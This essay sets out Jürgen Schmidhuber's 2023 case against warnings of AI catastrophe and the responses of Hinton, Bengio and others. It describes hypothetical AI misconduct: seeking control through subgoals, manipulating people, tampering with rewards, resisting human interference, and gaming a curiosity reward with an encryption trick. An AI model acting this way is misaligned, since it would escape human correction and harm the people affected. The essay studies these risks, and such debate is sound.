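# Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2023 case against warnings of AI catastrophe

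## Schmidhuber, Hinton and Bengio in the spring of 2023

In May and June 2023 the German computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber gave several interviews in which he argued that fears of an AI catastrophe were misplaced. Two of the best-known researchers in his field, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, had recently begun to warn that AI might cause human extinction. All three had spent decades working on neural networks, programs loosely modelled on the brain that learn from examples and underlie chatbots such as ChatGPT. All three also expected machines to become more intelligent than people. Schmidhuber thought that nobody could stop AI and that it would, on the whole, serve people well.

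In this debate, an existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its makers or users intend. Loss of control means that AI systems act on their own goals and people can no longer correct or stop them. Hinton and Bengio feared that a failure of alignment would lead to loss of control, and also that people would use an obedient AI to do harm.

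### Schmidhuber and the quarrel over credit

Schmidhuber, born in Munich in 1963, became known for long short-term memory (LSTM), a neural network that reads a sequence step by step and learns what to keep in memory, so that an early word can still affect a prediction many steps later. He and his former student Sepp Hochreiter published the best-known paper on it in 1997, and in the 2010s LSTM became the dominant technique for many language tasks. He became a director of IDSIA, a Swiss AI laboratory, in 1995, and has worked at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST) in Saudi Arabia since 2021. According to his KAUST staff profile, *Jürgen Schmidhuber*, he has wanted since his mid-teens to build a self-improving AI that surpasses human intelligence.

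Newspapers have called Schmidhuber the "father of AI", a title that few in the field take literally. He has named the Soviet mathematician Alexey Ivakhnenko as the father of deep learning, the branch of AI that uses neural networks with many layers. When the Guardian used the phrase "father of AI" in 2023, Mikio Braun joked that the newspaper was handing out meaningless titles, since it had already called Hinton one of three "godfathers". The other two are Bengio and Yann LeCun, and the three shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour. In a 2015 article, Schmidhuber complained that they cited one another heavily and failed to credit the field's pioneers. LeCun told the New York Times that Schmidhuber was "manically obsessed with recognition" and claimed credit he did not deserve. Schmidhuber replied that LeCun had given no examples. Their dispute over credit has no bearing on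 whether AI is dangerous, and LeCun, like Schmidhuber, rejected the extinction warnings.

### From the pause letter to the extinction statement

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated 22 March 2023, asked all AI laboratories to stop, for at least six months, training systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that month. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly, and on developers and independent experts to use the time to write safety protocols that outsiders could audit. It did not ask for a halt to AI research in general. By 5 May the letter had 27,565 signatures, including those of Bengio, Elon Musk and Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, but Hinton did not sign.

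On 1 May, Hinton announced that he had left Google, as Prakash (2023) reported in *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ just quit Google*. He was 75 and had worked there since 2013. He had no complaint about Google's conduct, but he wanted to discuss safety without weighing the effect on its business. Taylor (2023), in *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ warns of ‘nightmare scenario’*, quotes him as saying, "As long as I'm paid by Google, I can't do that." Two days later, O'Brien (2023) noted in *A wave of A.I. luminaries are sending out grim warnings* that the alarmed scientists disagreed about what the dangers were.

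The Guardian published its interview with Schmidhuber on 7 May. The headline, which Braun reproduced, presented the rise of AI as inevitable and nothing to fear. The line beneath it gave his belief that AI would outgrow human intelligence and then ignore people. Forbes published an interview with him in late May. This account of both interviews relies on what other people wrote about them.

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and put that risk beside pandemics and nuclear war. A short preamble gives the statement's purpose as making it easier to voice concern about the most severe risks and letting experts who shared the concern see how many others did. The signatories listed in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) include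 Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but nobody from the leadership of Meta, where LeCun worked. The next day the BBC ran a headline that Bengio felt "lost" over his life's work. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio denied ever having said those words.

Schmidhuber recorded a longer interview on 15 June with the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk. The show notes, *Prof. Jürgen Schmidhuber* (Scarfe and Duggar, 2023), quote him as saying he was "much more worried about 60 year old technology", by which he meant nuclear weapons.

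### Hinton's case

For most of his career, Hinton assumed that computer models were inferior to the brain. He changed his mind when he compared how the two pass on what they learn. A neural network stores its knowledge in its weights, the numbers that set the strength of each connection between its artificial neurons. Engineers can run thousands of identical copies of a network, show each copy different data, and average the resulting changes to the weights. Every copy then holds what all of them have learned. In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence* (2023), Hinton gave this as the reason a chatbot can learn thousands of times more than any one person. People can't share knowledge this way. Someone who knows quantum mechanics has to teach it, which Hinton called "a long, painful process" at the EmTech Digital conference in early May (Brown, *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey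 Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*).

The difference in size made this more striking to him. The brain has about 100 trillion connections, and the technology underlying ChatGPT had, by his estimate, between 500 billion and a trillion. Yet he reckoned that GPT-4 knew hundreds of times more than any human. Hamilton (2023) reported in *The ‘godfather of AI’ says he’s scared tech will get smarter* that he suggested it might have a better learning algorithm than the brain. The comparison is rough. Copies pool their learning in this way during training, but the copies of the finished chatbot that answered the public in 2023 did not update one another as they talked. Knowing a great deal is also different from wanting anything, so Hinton needed a further step to argue that such systems were dangerous.

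Hinton thought a machine's motive for seeking power could come from subgoals, the intermediate aims that a system sets on the way to the goal its users have given it. Machines have no inborn drive to eat or stay alive, but he expected that someone would sooner or later give them the ability to create subgoals, and he noted that some versions of the technology already had it. He thought a capable system would soon work out that "getting more control is a very good subgoal", because control helps with almost any other aim, so nobody would have to program a desire for power. The system wouldn't need a body either, because it would have read every novel and all of Machiavelli and could manipulate people into acting for it.

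Hinton warned that bad actors might use AI directly, to sway elections or fight wars, and might also let machines set their own subgoals. Taylor reports his "nightmare scenario", in which Vladimir Putin gives robots that ability. Hinton suggested a treaty against weaponised AI as a first step, modelled on the 1997 Chemical Weapons Convention. Hamilton observes that the convention did not prevent what investigators found were likely chlorine and sarin attacks in Syria.

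Hinton said he had no solution and was not sure one existed. In *The 'godfather of A.I.' says his technology is a bigger threat* (Daniel, 2023), he called a pause "utterly unrealistic" and argued that if the United States stopped, China would not. Competition between Google and Microsoft also made a pause unlikely, as did the benefits of AI in medicine. He wanted development to continue, with comparable resources going into making it safe. He and Schmidhuber therefore agreed that no one could stop AI. Hinton concluded that work on controlling it was urgent. He saw one reason for hope, which was that even rival countries have a motive to cooperate, because an AI takeover would be bad for all of them.

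### Bengio's case

Bengio, a professor at the University of Montreal and founder of the Mila research institute, signed the pause letter. He explained in *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test* that progress had sped up unexpectedly and that he would probably not have signed a year earlier. He wrote that machines could now pass for people in conversation, which made them useful for political manipulation, and that since ChatGPT's release companies had been under commercial pressure to rush and to abandon the openness of earlier research. He also worried about power concentrating in a few people, companies or countries. He said it was technically wrong to think that GPT-4 itself would become autonomous and threaten humanity. According to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*, he complained at the press conference after the letter's release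 that society was not ready for the negative uses of powerful tools. He had little hope that the companies would slow down, but thought the letter was worth signing because it might start a public debate.

At that stage he still gave most weight to harms near at hand, on the ground that distant risks are more uncertain. By late May he was writing about extinction. Bengio, in *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, defines a potentially rogue AI as an autonomous system that could behave in ways catastrophically harmful to a large fraction of humans, and argues towards it in five steps:

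1. Brains are biological machines, so a machine can in principle have human-level intelligence.
2. A computer that learned as well as a human would generally surpass humans, because it can copy itself, combine what the copies learn, and read far more than any person.
3. Engineers already train systems to pursue goals by rewarding them for success. With the abilities in step 2, such a system would be an autonomous superintelligence.
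4. That system could turn rogue unless its goals guaranteed that it would avoid harming people. Asked to fix climate change, it might design a virus that kills most of humanity, because its instructions had not defined harm well enough.
5. Nobody yet knows how to give that guarantee. Once the principles of superintelligence are known, therefore, someone could build a rogue AI.

Bengio stresses that the argument shows only that such a system is possible. To argue that one might well arise, he describes several routes. The simplest is deliberate misuse. If the method is public and the hardware cheap, one genocidal person is enough, whereas a nuclear bomb takes huge capital and expertise. Another is carelessness under competition, where an army or a company gives its AI more autonomy to gain an edge and the AI adopts a harmful subgoal. In a third, which he calls wireheading, a system discovers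 how to tamper with its own reward and then treats human attempts to interfere as a threat. He adds a slower process like natural selection, in which developers keep copying the systems that perform best and so favour autonomy and skill at deception.

The deliberate route needs the fewest assumptions: a sufficiently capable system and one malicious owner. For the accidental routes, Bengio relied largely on thought experiments and analogies, such as drug addicts, or corporations that lobby to change the laws meant to restrain them. These show how meeting a measurable target can fail to serve the purpose behind it, but they give little idea of how often or how badly an AI would go wrong in this way.

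A month later Bengio, in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, answered his critics' objections one by one and put numbers on the timing. He had once expected superhuman AI in 20 to 100 years; ChatGPT and GPT-4 had brought his estimate down to between 5 and 20, with 95% confidence. He declined to give a single probability of catastrophe, and instead offered readers a formula for working out their own:

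P(catastrophe) ≈ P_A × [1 − (1 − P_B)(1 − P_C)] × (1 − P_D)

P_A is the probability that within ten years people will know how to build a superhuman AI at a price a midsize company can afford. Given that, P_B is the probability that someone deliberately gives such an AI a catastrophic goal, and P_C is the probability that someone's instructions accidentally make it autonomous and dangerously misaligned. The bracket is the probability that at least one of these two things happens, assuming they are independent. P_D is the probability that existing defences then hold. Setting all four at 50% gives about 19%. Raising only P_D to 90% lowers the result to just under 4%.

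Much of the disagreement with Schmidhuber, who expected good AI to keep bad AI in check, therefore concerns P_D. Bengio accepted that a large and varied set of safe AIs could help to counter a rogue one, but he doubted they would be ready in time, because people would first have to learn how to build them. He most feared a sudden algorithmic advance that would put one system so far ahead that no other could restrain it. For that reason he wanted governments to consider keeping the code and weights of the most powerful general-purpose systems out of public hands, ideally leaving their development to neutral international organisations. He answered the objection that it was already too late by pointing to climate activists, who keep working because they can still reduce future harm.

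Hinton and Bengio have continued their warnings. In October 2025 they signed a call to ban the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support for it, as The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* reports. But each has now also suggested a remedy. In an October 2023 abstract for the Schwartz Reisman Institute (2023), Hinton described the most urgent research question as how to ensure that AIs never want to take control. In August 2025 he proposed giving them "maternal instincts", because a mother and her baby were the only case he knew of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one. He left the question of how to build such an instinct to future research. Bengio said in January 2026 that he had become more optimistic about a technical solution.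 In 2025 he had founded a non-profit, LawZero, to develop what he calls Scientist AI, a system that models the world and answers questions but has no goals of its own. He had sketched that idea in the 2023 FAQ, where he also acknowledged that anyone who obtained such a system could write a program to turn its answers into actions.

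## Why Schmidhuber thought the dangers were overstated

Schmidhuber made five arguments about the nearer term in his interviews of May and June 2023. He told the Guardian that nobody can stop AI, that most AI research improves people's lives, that people can turn AI tools against those who abuse them, and that nuclear weapons are the greater worry. On Machine Learning Street Talk in June, he repeated his points about AI being unstoppable and nuclear weapons being worse, and put more emphasis on commercial incentives. He also added a fifth argument, that open-source AI would help bring the technology to everyone.

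In June he also questioned the motives behind the warnings. According to the show notes, *Prof. Jürgen Schmidhuber*, he found the open letters "weird" and thought some of their writers were "just seeking attention", because AI dystopias attract more of it than documentaries about AI in healthcare. He may well be right about audiences, but a writer who wants attention can still be right about the danger. By one count, more than 250 university professors also signed the extinction statement, and each gets little publicity from being on such a long list.

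### A moratorium that nobody would join

Schmidhuber told the Guardian that countries might have very different goals and so would not all take part in a moratorium. According to a critic's summary, he asked in Forbes what the point was of calling for action when there was no "we" to take it. His claim is strong as far as incentives go. A state that stops alone gives up the economic and military benefits of AI without removing the danger, because its rivals carry on.

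Hinton accepted nearly all of this. In late 2023, in WNYC Studios' *Geoffrey Hinton*, he said it was not unreasonable to think people would be better off without AI, as they might have been without fossil fuels. But he thought only a United Nations that really worked could possibly stop it. Balakrishnan and McIntyre, in *AI can't be slowed down, Hinton says*, report that he also cited the economic incentive to speed up as an obstacle. He thought this made research on controlling AI more urgent. He also distrusted the comfort of believing AI was inevitable. Daniel reports that he consoled himself for his own part in building the technology with "the normal excuse" that somebody else would otherwise have done it.

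Schmidhuber's claim that nobody can halt AI doesn't show that AI is safe, so he needed a separate argument that it is. People can't stop hurricanes either, but they still board up their windows. His claim was also broader than the pause letter's proposal, which was only for a temporary halt.

Bengio disputed the idea that nothing can happen until everyone agrees. In *Yoshua Bengio on Why AI Labs are "Playing Dice with Humanity's Future"*, he admitted to the journalist Lovely that no law could force China and Russia to follow Western rules. He suggested a club of countries that accept minimum safety standards, trade freely with one another and put up barriers against AI products from outside, much as some governments want to tax carbon-heavy imports. Outsiders would then have a reason to join. A great power probably would not give up a military advantage for market access, but a club can start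 with a few members. The researcher Katja Grace questioned whether AI development is a race. She compared AI developers to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore, where a person who sprints may drown along with everyone else. If states saw their position that way, each would have a selfish reason to slow down.

Schmidhuber thought people could still influence AI. He said in June that it could not be stopped but could be "channeled in a very natural way that is good for humankind", and he had largely the market in mind.

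### What buyers reward

Fox News' *Does artificial intelligence pose threat to humanity?* reports that Schmidhuber told the Guardian that "in 95% of all cases" AI research is about making human lives longer, healthier and easier. In June he spoke of "a tremendous bias towards good AI", meaning AI that is good for humans. This bias is commercial, since people pay for AI that helps them. Companies that make helpful AI grow, and companies that sell something harmful lose their customers. ChatGPT is a fair example. OpenAI spent months on safety checks for GPT-4 and gave up some of the model's usefulness to prevent bad behavior, and it would have struggled to sell a chatbot that abused its users.

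Schmidhuber's 95% is a share of research, not the probability that humanity survives, and he does not seem to have based it on a count of projects. It also does little to separate safe work from dangerous work, because the accidental catastrophes Hinton and Bengio describe start from a useful aim, such as fixing the climate, and research with such aims would fall within the 95%.

Schmidhuber seems never to have published a probability of survival. The closest he came was in a 2011 email exchange, *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*, when he was asked how likely it was that badly done AI would wipe people out and answered, "Low for the next few months." Hinton, by contrast, gave a gut figure of 10 to 20% in a podcast transcribed by The Singju Post (2025). Without a rough figure from Schmidhuber, it is hard to tell how exaggerated he thought the warnings were. He conceded in June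 that "there is no proof that we will be safe forever", and he supported alignment research while doubting how far people could control the goals of advanced systems. Someone with those views could consistently support much of the safety research Hinton was asking for.

Bengio disagreed about the market mechanism, telling Lovely that capitalism left to itself ignores externalities, the costs that fall on people outside a sale. A company that makes its AI safer pays the whole cost while everyone shares the benefit, so a competitor that spends less on safety can undercut its prices. Bengio estimated that safety accounts for something like 97% of a new drug's cost, and he expected that safe AI might also be slower and more expensive. Drug companies pay for safety because regulators make them. Buyers will punish a product that harms them, but they have less reason to punish one that harms strangers,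 and armies buy autonomous weapons to harm people.

Bengio told listeners of WNYC Studios that discovering a safe design would not be enough either. Even if scientists knew how to build both a safe AI and a dangerous one with goals of its own, and chose the safe one, somebody else could still choose the dangerous design.

### Turning the tools against bad actors

Schmidhuber told the Guardian that bad actors can use the same AI that now improves lives, but that other people can use it against them. This argument is strongest when it is about resources. Far more people, money and computing power are devoted to stopping crime and terrorism than to committing them, so if both sides have similar tools, the larger side should usually win.

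Whether defenders can use AI to counter attackers who also use it depends on the offence-defence balance, that is, whether the technology helps attackers more than defenders. Schmidhuber's argument assumes that AI favours defenders, or at least doesn't favour attackers by much, and that defenders have the tools in time. The balance may well differ between fields. A software company can use AI to find and fix flaws in its own code before an attacker finds them. With an engineered virus, the attacker needs one successful release, while defenders have to detect the outbreak, develop a vaccine or treatment and get it to very many people.

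A very good defence can also fail if there are many attacks. If it has a 99% chance of stopping each attack, independently of the others, the chance that it stops all of a hundred is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so there is a 63% chance that at least one gets through. Stopping 99% of attempted frauds would be an excellent result for a bank, but the same record against attacks that could each kill a large part of humanity would probably end in catastrophe.

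Bengio based what he called a "Plan B" on the idea of using good AI to counter bad AI. If North Korea had an AI that was better at programming than any human, he told Lovely, the only defence against its cyberattacks would be AI systems expert in cyber defence. He wanted a group of democracies to prepare such systems, since companies were mostly looking at commercial uses. The group would have to follow the best safety rules to avoid creating the runaway AI it was meant to guard against, and submit to democratic oversight so that nobody used the systems to attack. Schmidhuber expected good AI to check bad AI more or less automatically, whereas Bengio thought somebody had to organise the defence and feared they would be too late.

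### Nuclear weapons as the greater worry

Schmidhuber told both interviewers that nuclear weapons worried him much more than AI. In June he said they could "wipe out civilization within two hours, without any AI", and the comparison with hydrogen bombs appears again in the episode notes for *Jurgen Schmidhuber on Humans co-existing with AIs* (2025). The comparison gives some reason to worry about nuclear weapons first, since thousands of them already exist, whereas the catastrophes Hinton and Bengio described required systems that nobody had built in 2023.

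But a greater danger from nuclear weapons does not make AI less dangerous. Suppose nuclear war had a 10% chance of destroying civilisation this century and AI a 5% chance. Nuclear weapons would be the greater worry, but the 5% risk from AI would remain. A ranking matters when two causes compete for the same money or attention. Even then, the useful comparison is how much another year of work would reduce each risk, and Schmidhuber did not make that comparison. The extinction statement named AI alongside nuclear war as a priority without ranking them. Hinton ranked AI against climate change without dismissing either. He told Reuters that climate change was a huge risk too, but that AI might end up being more urgent, and that with climate change people at least knew what to do.

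Schmidhuber himself had given a reason to be careful with such rankings in the 2011 *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*, where he guessed that the risks from AI were "less predictable" than other existential risks, such as advanced nanotechnology.

### "AI for all" and the Google memo

Open-source AI is AI whose code, and usually whose trained weights, anyone may download, run and change. A model is open-weight if its maker releases only the weights. CFG's *Beyond the binary* explains that both kinds of release let other people reuse and adapt the model.

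The motto of Schmidhuber's company is "AI∀", where ∀ is the logical symbol for "for all". In June he said that open-source innovation could help achieve this goal. Openness is a response to the fear that a few firms, states or people will control AI strong enough to dominate everyone else. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* presents the case for openness in terms of ownership. Someone who holds the weights owns the AI outright, while a company's customer uses it on the company's terms. If AI becomes central to the economy, that difference could divide people into "free yeomen" and "corporate serfs".

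Schmidhuber's reason for optimism is the falling price of computing. In a later exchange, *Interview with Jürgen Schmidhuber*, he predicted that a data centre worth $500 billion would be worth $50 billion in five years and $5 billion in ten, and that smaller machines running open-source software would therefore take over its work. This would make today's best AI cheap, but it would not by itself give everyone the best AI available at the time, because the richest companies can use the same fall in price to build larger systems.

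Schmidhuber had an unexpected ally inside Google. On 4 May, three days before the Guardian interview, Patel and Ahmad (2023) published a leaked memo by a Google researcher in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*. Bloomberg identified the researcher as Luke Sernau, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google and OpenAI struggling to keep up with open-source AI* (2023). Sernau argued that neither Google nor OpenAI had a moat, or lasting advantage over competitors, and that open-source developers were overtaking both.

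Sernau's evidence came from a few weeks in March and April. Somebody had leaked the weights of LLaMA, a language model made by Meta, and hobbyists soon had it running on laptops and improved it by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on new examples. A method called low-rank adaptation (LoRA) made fine-tuning cheap. Weights are stored in large tables of numbers called matrices. For a matrix of 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, LoRA keeps the original numbers fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices, say 4,096 × 8 and 8 × 4,096. Training then adjusts 65,536 numbers instead of nearly 16.8 million. Sernau wrote that outsiders were doing things with $100 and 13 billion parameters (another word for weights) that Google struggled to do with $10 million and 540 billion. One such model, Koala, cost $100 to train, and in more than half of comparisons users either preferred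 it to ChatGPT or had no preference. He asked who would pay for a restricted product when a free one was about as good.

Patel and Ahmad printed a note saying that they disagreed with the memo and that it gave one employee's opinion. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also rejected its conclusions. Much of the progress the memo described depended on large companies. The hobbyists had started from a model that Meta had paid to train, and the makers of Vicuna, one of the most successful variants, had trained it on ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online. The chip company Cerebras had by then released models trained from scratch, but they used GPT-3's 2020 design. Sernau had good evidence that adapting a capable model had become cheap, but much less evidence that outsiders could build a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time. He also called Meta the one clear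 winner, because everyone was improving its architecture for free, so openness could strengthen a large company as well as weaken it.

The memo also lent support to people who feared open release. Sernau thought the companies' control over how people used their models was "a fiction", since anyone with a forbidden purpose could use a free model instead. Hinton saw the availability of free models as a threat. At his public lecture in Cambridge on 25 May, described in CSER's *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture* (2023), an audience member asked him about open and closed AI. He replied, "How do you feel about open source development of nuclear weapons?" He told reporters afterwards that open source "enables more crazies to do crazy things", according to Tech Monitor. He repeated the nuclear comparison several times. Balakrishnan and McIntyre quote him likening the release of big models to selling nuclear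 weapons at Radio Shack, an American chain of electronics shops, and in Benzinga's *'Let's Open Source Nuclear Weapons Too'* he uses the comparison against LeCun.

The comparison is crude, because language models have many peaceful uses, while bombs have hardly any. No model that hobbyists were running in 2023 was close to a weapon of mass destruction. Hinton's point still holds in a narrower form. A company that keeps a model on its own servers can watch for abuse and cut off the abuser. Once people have downloaded the weights, nobody can recall them, and the cheap fine-tuning that Sernau admired can also remove a model's safeguards.

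Defenders of openness, including LeCun, often point to ordinary software, where public code has let many readers find flaws. The Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig rejected the parallel in Transformer's *Lawrence Lessig is very worried about freely available AI model weights*. He granted that current models were unlikely to pose a significant risk, but said future ones might, and that nobody had tried to prevent nuclear war by giving every country a bomb. The two cases also differ in a more practical way, because maintainers of public code can send out repairs that users want to install, while a person misusing a downloaded model will not install a repair that stops him.

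Schmidhuber had already predicted in the 2011 *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI* that once somebody posted a workable recipe for self-improving AI, many users would give their AIs goals that partly conflicted with those of humans. A reader commented that he was shocked Schmidhuber had not drawn the obvious conclusion that whoever found the recipe shouldn't publish it.

Bengio feared concentrated power as much as Schmidhuber did. The worst outcome he described to Lovely was an authoritarian world government that used AI to watch everyone and lasted a thousand years. When he signed the pause letter, one of his complaints was that AI companies had become less open. But for the most powerful systems he wanted democratic oversight that increased with their abilities, and perhaps public laboratories in place of private ones, with the code and weights not released publicly. That plan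 depends on institutions that did not exist in 2023 and that would have to stay honest once they held the technology. Schmidhuber's plan needs no new institutions, but it does need AI to favour defenders, because an open model reaches attackers and defenders at the same time.

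## What he expects of AI beyond human level, and how critics responded

Schmidhuber's arguments about the nearer term treat AI as a tool that people use well or badly, but he doesn't expect it to remain one. In Scientific American's *Falling Walls*, he recalled that he was already aiming at superintelligence in his 1987 diploma thesis, through programs that improve how they learn. When the interviewer in the 2011 *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI* asked how likely it was that an AI of about human level would make itself massively superhuman within hours or days, he answered, "High for the next few decades."

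In January 2012, Schmidhuber gave a talk at TEDxLausanne, which the Kurzweil Library printed as *When creative machines overtake man*. He said human-dominated history was converging on a point around 2040 that he calls Omega, with each great chapter starting when a quarter of the time between the previous chapter's start and Omega remains. Modern humans left Africa 40,000 years before Omega, farming began 10,000 years before it, and the Greeks and the major religions came 2,500 years before it. The pattern continues with the Renaissance, the late 19th century and the arrival of the web around 2000, and the next chapter is due at about 2030. This is weak evidence, because he chose the events knowing which dates he needed. His better argument is the falling price of computing. At the rate he expects, the same money would buy a million times more computing after thirty years.

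He expects most of what follows Omega to happen away from Earth, because space is hostile to people but suits robots, and nearly all matter and energy are there. He said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that the solar system receives two billion times more solar energy than the Earth does, which is about right. He expects AIs to build self-replicating robot factories, form an ecology of trillions of competing kinds, and fill the visible universe within a few multiples of its present age. The accelerating expansion of the universe probably puts most galaxies out of reach, but his forecast for the solar system doesn't depend on reaching them. In Lausanne he advised his listeners not to think in terms of humans against robots, and to see humankind as "a stepping stone (not the last one)" towards greater complexity.

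These AIs would set their own goals rather than follow instructions. In *A Masterclass from the Pioneer of Artificial Intelligence*, Schmidhuber (2024) distinguishes AIs that imitate people from AIs that set their own goals, as babies do when they invent little experiments. He thinks an AI without that freedom will never become as smart as one that has it. In 2011 he wrote that all attempts to ensure that only provably friendly AIs exist "seem doomed". So in the long run he has to rely on what the AIs happen to want, rather than on human control, to keep people safe.

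### Interested in people, then bored by them

Schmidhuber has made two seemingly conflicting claims about how AIs beyond human level would regard people. In The Hindu's *AIs won't really rule us, they will be very interested in us* (2017), he said that AIs would be "super interested" in humans and in their own origins. In BCG's *Looking into the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, an interview from about the same time, he said they would be interested mainly in other superintelligent AIs, and would be no more interested in humans than humans are in ants.

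The two remarks describe successive stages. He told The Hindu that the fascination would last as long as AIs did not understand life and civilisation, and that later they would care more about their own kind and emigrate. He had been clearer on the podcast in 2018, where he said that AIs would study life until they understood it and then lose interest, "like anybody who loses interest in things he understands". He said this would give people a kind of protection, at least in the long run.

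A theory of interest lies behind these remarks. Artificial curiosity is Schmidhuber's method of rewarding an AI for finding data that improve its own model of the world. His 1990 version rewarded an agent for errors in its predictions. That has an obvious flaw: nobody can predict the snow on an untuned television, so the agent might watch it for ever. From 1991 he rewarded improvement instead. Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, gives the mature version. The agent stores everything it has sensed and done. A compressor, for instance a neural network, searches this history for regularities that let it store the same history in fewer bits. Whenever it succeeds, the agent gets a reward in proportion to the saving:

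reward = bits needed before learning − bits needed after learning

A separate controller learns to choose the actions that will bring in the most reward.

An agent that has recorded the positions of a thousand falling apples might need 10 million bits to store them. Once it learns the law of gravity, it can calculate most of the positions and store only the small deviations, in perhaps 1 million bits. Its reward is the 9 million bits saved. The next apple brings almost no reward, because the agent already knows the law. Schmidhuber calls data beautiful to an observer who can store them in few bits, and interesting while that number is still falling. An agent soon gets bored in a dark room, where it can already predict everything it sees, and in front of white noise, where there is nothing to learn.

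On this theory, people are interesting to an AI while it is still finding patterns in them. No one knows how long that would last. A machine that learns much faster than people might soon find all the patterns, but people keep producing new music, jokes and quarrels, so it might never find them all.

### Yudkowsky's encryption objection

Schmidhuber's 2008 paper presents curiosity mainly as an aid to external tasks. Most agents have such a task, and an agent that understands its world should do it better. He says he is ignoring the possibility that curiosity does harm and will "kill the cat". Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned about superintelligent AI, recalls that Schmidhuber went further at the 2009 Singularity Summit, proposing compression progress as the best and most moral goal for an AI because it would lead the AI to do science and make art.

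Yudkowsky objected in the question session that the agent could earn far more reward by building a device that encrypts a very regular string with a random secret key, shows the agent the result, and then reveals the key. Suppose the string is a million zeros and the key is 256 bits long. Good encryption makes the zeros look like noise, so the agent at first needs about a million bits to store the result. Once it has the key, it can replace the whole string with a short instruction to encrypt a million zeros with that key. If a description of the encryption method takes 10,000 bits, the first round earns the agent roughly 990,000 bits of reward. In later rounds it already knows the method, so each new key earns it more than 999,000.

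The trick defeats both of Schmidhuber's safeguards against boring data. The string resembles white noise while the key is secret, and is as predictable as a dark room once the agent learns the key. The reward comes from the change from one to the other, which the agent can repeat as often as it likes. The key has to come from outside, because an agent that already knew it would have nothing to discover. The agent must also have limited computing power, because an unlimited one could try all 2²⁵⁶ keys and compress the string at once. But every real agent is limited, and Schmidhuber designed the theory for limited observers.

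After a thousand rounds the agent has collected almost a billion bits of reward and learned a thousand random numbers, but no new physics. There may be a limited number of natural laws to discover, whereas the device can supply reward indefinitely. To earn reward faster, the agent would need more devices, memory and energy, and the reward gives it no reason to leave any of these for people.

One could try to repair the goal by rewarding only regularities that the agent did not plant itself. That would rule out this device, but scientists and composers also arrange their own surprises. A composer writes the melody whose pattern the listener then discovers, and Schmidhuber wanted to reward that. The repair would have to separate worthwhile surprises from worthless ones, and counting bits was supposed to make that value judgement unnecessary. Yudkowsky (2011) argues more generally, in *Complex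 Value Systems in Friendly AI*, that no such simple goal will produce a good future. Schmidhuber co-edited the conference volume that included the paper, but he does not seem to have answered the objection in print.

The objection is a reason not to trust curiosity as the main goal of a system clever enough to search for the best way of scoring, and Schmidhuber's long-run forecast is about such systems. Artificial curiosity can still be a sound research method, because a small agent with an external task and a modest learning algorithm will probably never discover the trick of building an encryption device.

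### Would uninterested AIs be harmless?

Schmidhuber reasons that people fight those who share their goals. Politicians take an interest in other politicians and frogs in other frogs, because those are their possible partners and rivals. He told BCG that people don't kill ants just because they are smarter than ants, and that all the ants on Earth still weigh about as much as all the humans. (This is probably too generous to the ants. Schultheiss and colleagues estimated in 2022 that their biomass is about a fifth of humanity's.)

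This is a fair answer to films in which machines hate people, but a poor one to Hinton and Bengio, who did not assume any hatred. Two beings can have different goals and still need the same land. A builder who pours concrete over an anthill has nothing against the ants. He doesn't check for them because they don't interest him. Schmidhuber partly conceded this to The Hindu. Asked whether humans might go the way of the Neanderthals, he said no and pointed to the many frogs still alive, but he also said that people had accidentally exterminated many species. Frogs are a weak example, since Luedtke and colleagues reported in 2023 that about two in five amphibian species face extinction, most often because of habitat loss.

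Ants have done well alongside people because they are tiny, breed fast and can live in the cracks of a pavement. Humans need farmland, fresh water and a fairly narrow range of temperatures. In those respects, humans are more like the other great apes, which are all endangered even though hardly anyone wishes them harm.

Schmidhuber's best reply is that space has abundant resources. The Earth catches only one part in two billion of the Sun's light, so AIs would have little to gain by fighting over it. But they would start on Earth, where the mines, power stations and factories are, and they would need a large industry there to launch the first robots into space. Competition for the Earth's resources would therefore be sharpest at the beginning. Abundance may not protect people later either. AIs that surrounded the Sun with solar panels would leave the Earth dark unless they deliberately left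 a gap. The gap would take less than a billionth of their energy, so even slight concern for people would be enough reason to leave it. But AIs with no such concern would have no reason to, as Yudkowsky argued in a 2024 essay on whether superintelligences would spare the Earth a little sunlight.

People might also obstruct an AI, because they can switch it off or build new AIs that compete with it. So even an AI that cares only about its rivals has a reason to care about the people who build them.

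The earlier period of fascination is not obviously safe either. Biologists are very interested in frogs but still dissect them. A curious AI would have some reason to keep its subjects alive, since dead ones produce little new data, but under the theory it would be rewarded for what it learns from an experiment, with no penalty for harming the subject.

Schmidhuber's 2011 answers make the forecast even harder to rely on. He expected AIs with conflicting goals to compete, and physical laws and available resources to determine which ones multiplied and became dominant. If trillions of AIs compete for every niche, they will compete for the Earth too. Even if most of them left for the asteroids, people would still be in trouble if a few stayed behind and spread. Indifference would protect people only if nearly all the AIs were indifferent, or if the indifferent ones restrained the rest, which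 would require some interest in human affairs.

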